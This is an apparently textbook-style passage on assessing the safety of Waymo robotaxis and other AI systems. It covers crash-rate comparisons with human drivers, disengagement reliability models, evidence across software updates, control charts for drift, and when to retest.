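The results for San Francisco are much further apart. IIHS found a 35 percent reduction in all reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5 of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Weighting by location is better in principle, but it makes the 90 percent figure depend heavily on how well the model estimates each district's risk. Waymo's own injury rate is still nearly 50 percent lower than the IIHS human rate, even though it includes every alleged injury and the human rate includes only police-reported ones.

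In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate according to the paper, and 4 percent higher according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over that distance. The exact confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

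### Criticisms and Waymo's replies

A company that publishes its own safety record has an interest in the result. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from mandatory federal reports, that anyone can download the data, and that journals have reviewed the methods. The IIHS study is more independent, although it also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

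Some of the safety benefit comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes. The IIHS data support this reply. If crashes of unknown severity count as injuries for both groups, Waymo's injury rate was 75 percent lower than the human rate. It would still have been about 66 percent lower if crashes involving its empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes involving its occupied ones.

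Teoh and colleagues also point out that beating the average human driver does not make a car safe, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can answer the objection that its cars do better only because they are newer. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92 percent fewer than all human-driven cars.

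Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. Waymo's record therefore measures the cars and staff together, whether or not the cars count as autonomous, which some critics doubt. It applies to future service only if the cars keep getting the same help. The record is also limited to the places where Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and the hub's comparison does not cover freeways or heavy snow.

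Crash rates also include many events that the software could not have prevented. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, and in seven another vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind. One crash happened because a wheel came off, and in three a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. The review judged other drivers mostly or wholly responsible for 37 of the 45. The comparison with human drivers remains fair because the human benchmark also includes crashes that the driver did not cause. But engineers trying to improve the software will learn more from the few remaining cases than from the overall rate.

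Other failures never lead to a crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Delaying an ambulance can lead to a death without any collision, and crash figures would miss it. This is true even though Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo. Measuring this harm would require a separate count of blocked roads and delays to emergency vehicles.

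### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million needed to show a death rate no higher than the national one, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. Waymo's record includes at least one death, from a September 2025 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle. According to a former Waymo adviser cited by Understanding AI, Waymo was apparently not at fault.

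In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. The hub lists three crashes with serious injuries, a category that includes deaths, so at most three were fatal unless police reports are missing.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
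|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

With one fatal crash, the record would be fairly good evidence that Waymo's rate is below the human rate, but with two or three it would be suggestive at most. The human rate is also only roughly comparable, because it includes fast suburban roads where crashes are more often deadly. If Waymo's true rate is half the human rate, the fleet needs about 900 million miles to have a roughly 80 percent chance of showing that its rate is lower. At about 50 million miles a quarter, its pace in the spring of 2026, it would reach that total in about three years.

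Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but it can't reveal a new kind that only a robotaxi would cause.

### Disengagements as repeated events

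Before companies removed the human driver from self-driving cars, the main public measure of their progress was the disengagement, when the system or the safety driver ends automated driving. The same car can disengage many times, so statisticians treat disengagements as repeated events whose rate may change over time. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies 479 disengagements that four companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019.

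Their model multiplies a rate that all of a company's cars share by each car's mileage. If car $i$ drives $x_i(t)$ thousand miles on day $t$, its expected number of disengagements that day is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t).$$

The function $\lambda_0(t)$ is the rate per thousand miles, and reliability growth appears as a fall in it. Hong and colleagues tried three standard curves from software engineering and a flexible curve made of short joined pieces, called a spline. The best of the standard curves for Waymo was the Gompertz, whose rate is

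$$\lambda_0(t)=\theta_1\,\theta_2^{\,t}\,\theta_3^{\,\theta_2^{\,t}}\ln\theta_2\,\ln\theta_3 .$$

The modeled rate can rise before it falls. With the fitted values $\theta_1=102$, $\theta_2=0.9975$ and $\theta_3=0.162$, Waymo's rate started at 0.08 events per thousand miles, peaked at 0.09 after eight months and ended at 0.06. Cruise's rate fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, and Zoox's stayed near 0.6. Pony AI's fell from about 10 to 0.1, but the starting figure is unreliable because all its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall.

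*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) reanalyses the same events by month. It assumes that each company's rate changes by a constant percentage every month, and checks whether the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. For Waymo the variance was 2.03 times the Poisson value, so the Poisson standard error must be multiplied by $\sqrt{2.03}$, or about 1.4.

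| Company | Events | Thousand miles | Events per thousand miles | Change per month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1 to +1.0) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1 to −4.7) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20.4 to −6.2) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6 to +5.5) |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. Waymo's apparent improvement could be chance, and Pan and colleagues advise a developer in that position to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. These results differ from the 2021 study's partly because a rate that rises and then falls has little overall slope. The 2021 study found almost no difference between cars from the same company, which makes sense because they run the same software. But a new release or a harder route affects the whole fleet at once, which could explain why the monthly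 totals vary so much.

The number of disengagements is a poor measure of danger because it depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Suppose system A gets into 10 dangerous situations in 100,000 miles. Its driver takes over in nine of them and another 40 times as a precaution. Over the same distance, system B gets into 20 dangerous situations, and its driver takes over in only ten of them and another five times as a precaution. A has 49 disengagements and B has 15, although B is in danger twice as often and its driver misses ten dangerous situations instead of one. A company can also lower its count by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Once a car operates without a safety driver, there are no driver takeovers to count.

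### How much evidence survives an update

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. Both points are true, but a combined rate can hide a recent increase in crashes. If the first 250 million miles had produced 150 injury crashes and the latest 21.3 million had produced 33, the overall rate would still be 0.67 per million miles, even though cars running the newest software would be crashing more than two and a half times as often as before.

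A direct check compares the periods before and after a change. If the rate did not change, each of the $K$ crashes falls in the later period with probability equal to that period's share of the miles:

$$K_{\text{later}}\sim\text{Binomial}\!\left(K,\ \frac{m_{\text{later}}}{m_{\text{earlier}}+m_{\text{later}}}\right).$$

By the end of June 2025, Waymo had reported 34 airbag crashes in 96 million miles. The total is now 80, so there were 46 more in the next 175 million miles. If the crash rate had not changed, about 52 of the 80 would have occurred in the later period, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The data are consistent with a later rate between 52 percent lower and 15 percent higher than the earlier one. The mix of cities also changed between the two periods, so even a clear drop in the rate would not have proved that the software had improved.

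A large fleet can measure the rate of common outcomes separately for each release. Waymo (2026) had data for just over 220 million miles at the end of March and was adding about 17 million a month. At the present rate, a release that lasts one month would have about 11 injury crashes, which gives an interval of 0.3 to 1.2 crashes per million miles. That is enough data to show that the release is safer than human drivers, but too little to show that it is no worse than the previous release. A month of driving provides almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

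A smaller operator has to decide how much of its old evidence to keep. One method gives each old trial a weight $a$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a drone made 3,000 landings without a failure before an update and 500 after it. The 95 percent upper bound on the new version's failure rate is then about

$$\frac{3}{500+3{,}000\,a},$$

which is 0.6 percent if the old landings count for nothing, 0.27 percent with a weight of 0.2, and 0.09 percent if they count in full. With no failures in either period, the data do not help much in choosing the weight. The operator has to justify it by showing that the two versions behave alike, for example by running both on the same recorded flights.

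Pan and colleagues recommend treating every update as a repair. The developer records exactly what changed, retests the affected parts and compares the failure rate in service before and after the update. They recommend the same steps for changes outside the neural network, such as a new tool or data source, because evidence from one configuration may not hold for another.

### Control charts and drift

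A system's failure rate can also rise when nobody has changed it, because a camera ages or a city rebuilds its junctions. Factories have long used control charts to detect such changes. The monitor plots the failure rate for each period and raises an alarm when it goes outside limits set from past performance. For a fleet with a usual rate of $\bar u$ that drives $m$ million miles in a period, the limits are

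$$\bar u\pm3\sqrt{\bar u/m}.$$

At Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles and 17 million miles a month, the chart's upper limit is 1.27 per million miles, so 22 or more crashes in a month trigger an alarm. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 24 years. The chart typically detects a doubling of the rate within two months, but takes about seven months on average to detect a 50% increase. These figures assume Poisson variation. If the monthly counts varied as much as Waymo's disengagements did, false alarms would be far more common and the limits would have to be wider.

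A cumulative sum chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess from month to month. Starting from $S_0=0$, the monitor calculates

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+K_t-c\right),$$

where $K_t$ is the number of crashes in month $t$ and $c$ lies between the normal number and the number the monitor wants to detect. To separate 11 crashes a month from 17, a suitable $c$ is 14. Counts of 15, 17, 16, 18 and 17 would never reach 22, but they raise $S$ to 1, 4, 6, 10 and 13. If the alarm is set at 12, it sounds in the fifth month. The monitor sets the alarm level by simulating months with an unchanged rate and finding how often it would sound by mistake.

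Neither chart is much use for deaths, because a fleet would have to kill several people before the chart could show a trend. Monitoring therefore also covers the system's inputs and behaviour. A drone operator could track the brightness of the images, the detector's confidence and the share of landings the drone abandons. Pan and colleagues suggest combining such signals into one calibrated score and applying a sequential test. They warn that successive readings are not independent, which violates an assumption of many of these tests.

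A change in the inputs does not necessarily affect safety. With a million images a day, even a trivial difference in brightness will be statistically significant. The operator can estimate whether a change matters by recalculating the failure rate with the new share of each condition. More night landings, for example, would raise the parcel drone's failure rate even if the drone had not changed. Failures might also occur while the average image stays the same, for instance when low sun hits a newly painted roof.

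### What should trigger a new test

An operator should write down before release which events will trigger a new test, for the same reason that it fixes a failure criterion before a trial. The clearest triggers are changes to the software, the sensors or the area of operation. A car with a good record on city streets needs new evidence before it drives on freeways or in snow. A control chart alarm should also trigger a new test, as should a shift in the operational profile that raises the estimated failure rate above the limit.

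A single event can justify new tests if it shows a kind of failure that earlier tests did not cover. Thubron describes two possible examples in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. In October 2025, regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, and a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had only minor injuries. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Neither event measurably changes a crash rate based on 271 million miles, but testers can systematically vary the speeds, sight lines and positions in each scene.

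When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, groups of Waymos stood still at junctions across the city. A failure rate per mile treats failures as independent, but here one cause stopped many cars at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not show what happens when dozens block the same streets, so a test for this kind of failure has to cover the whole fleet, including the remote staff who answer the cars' requests for help.
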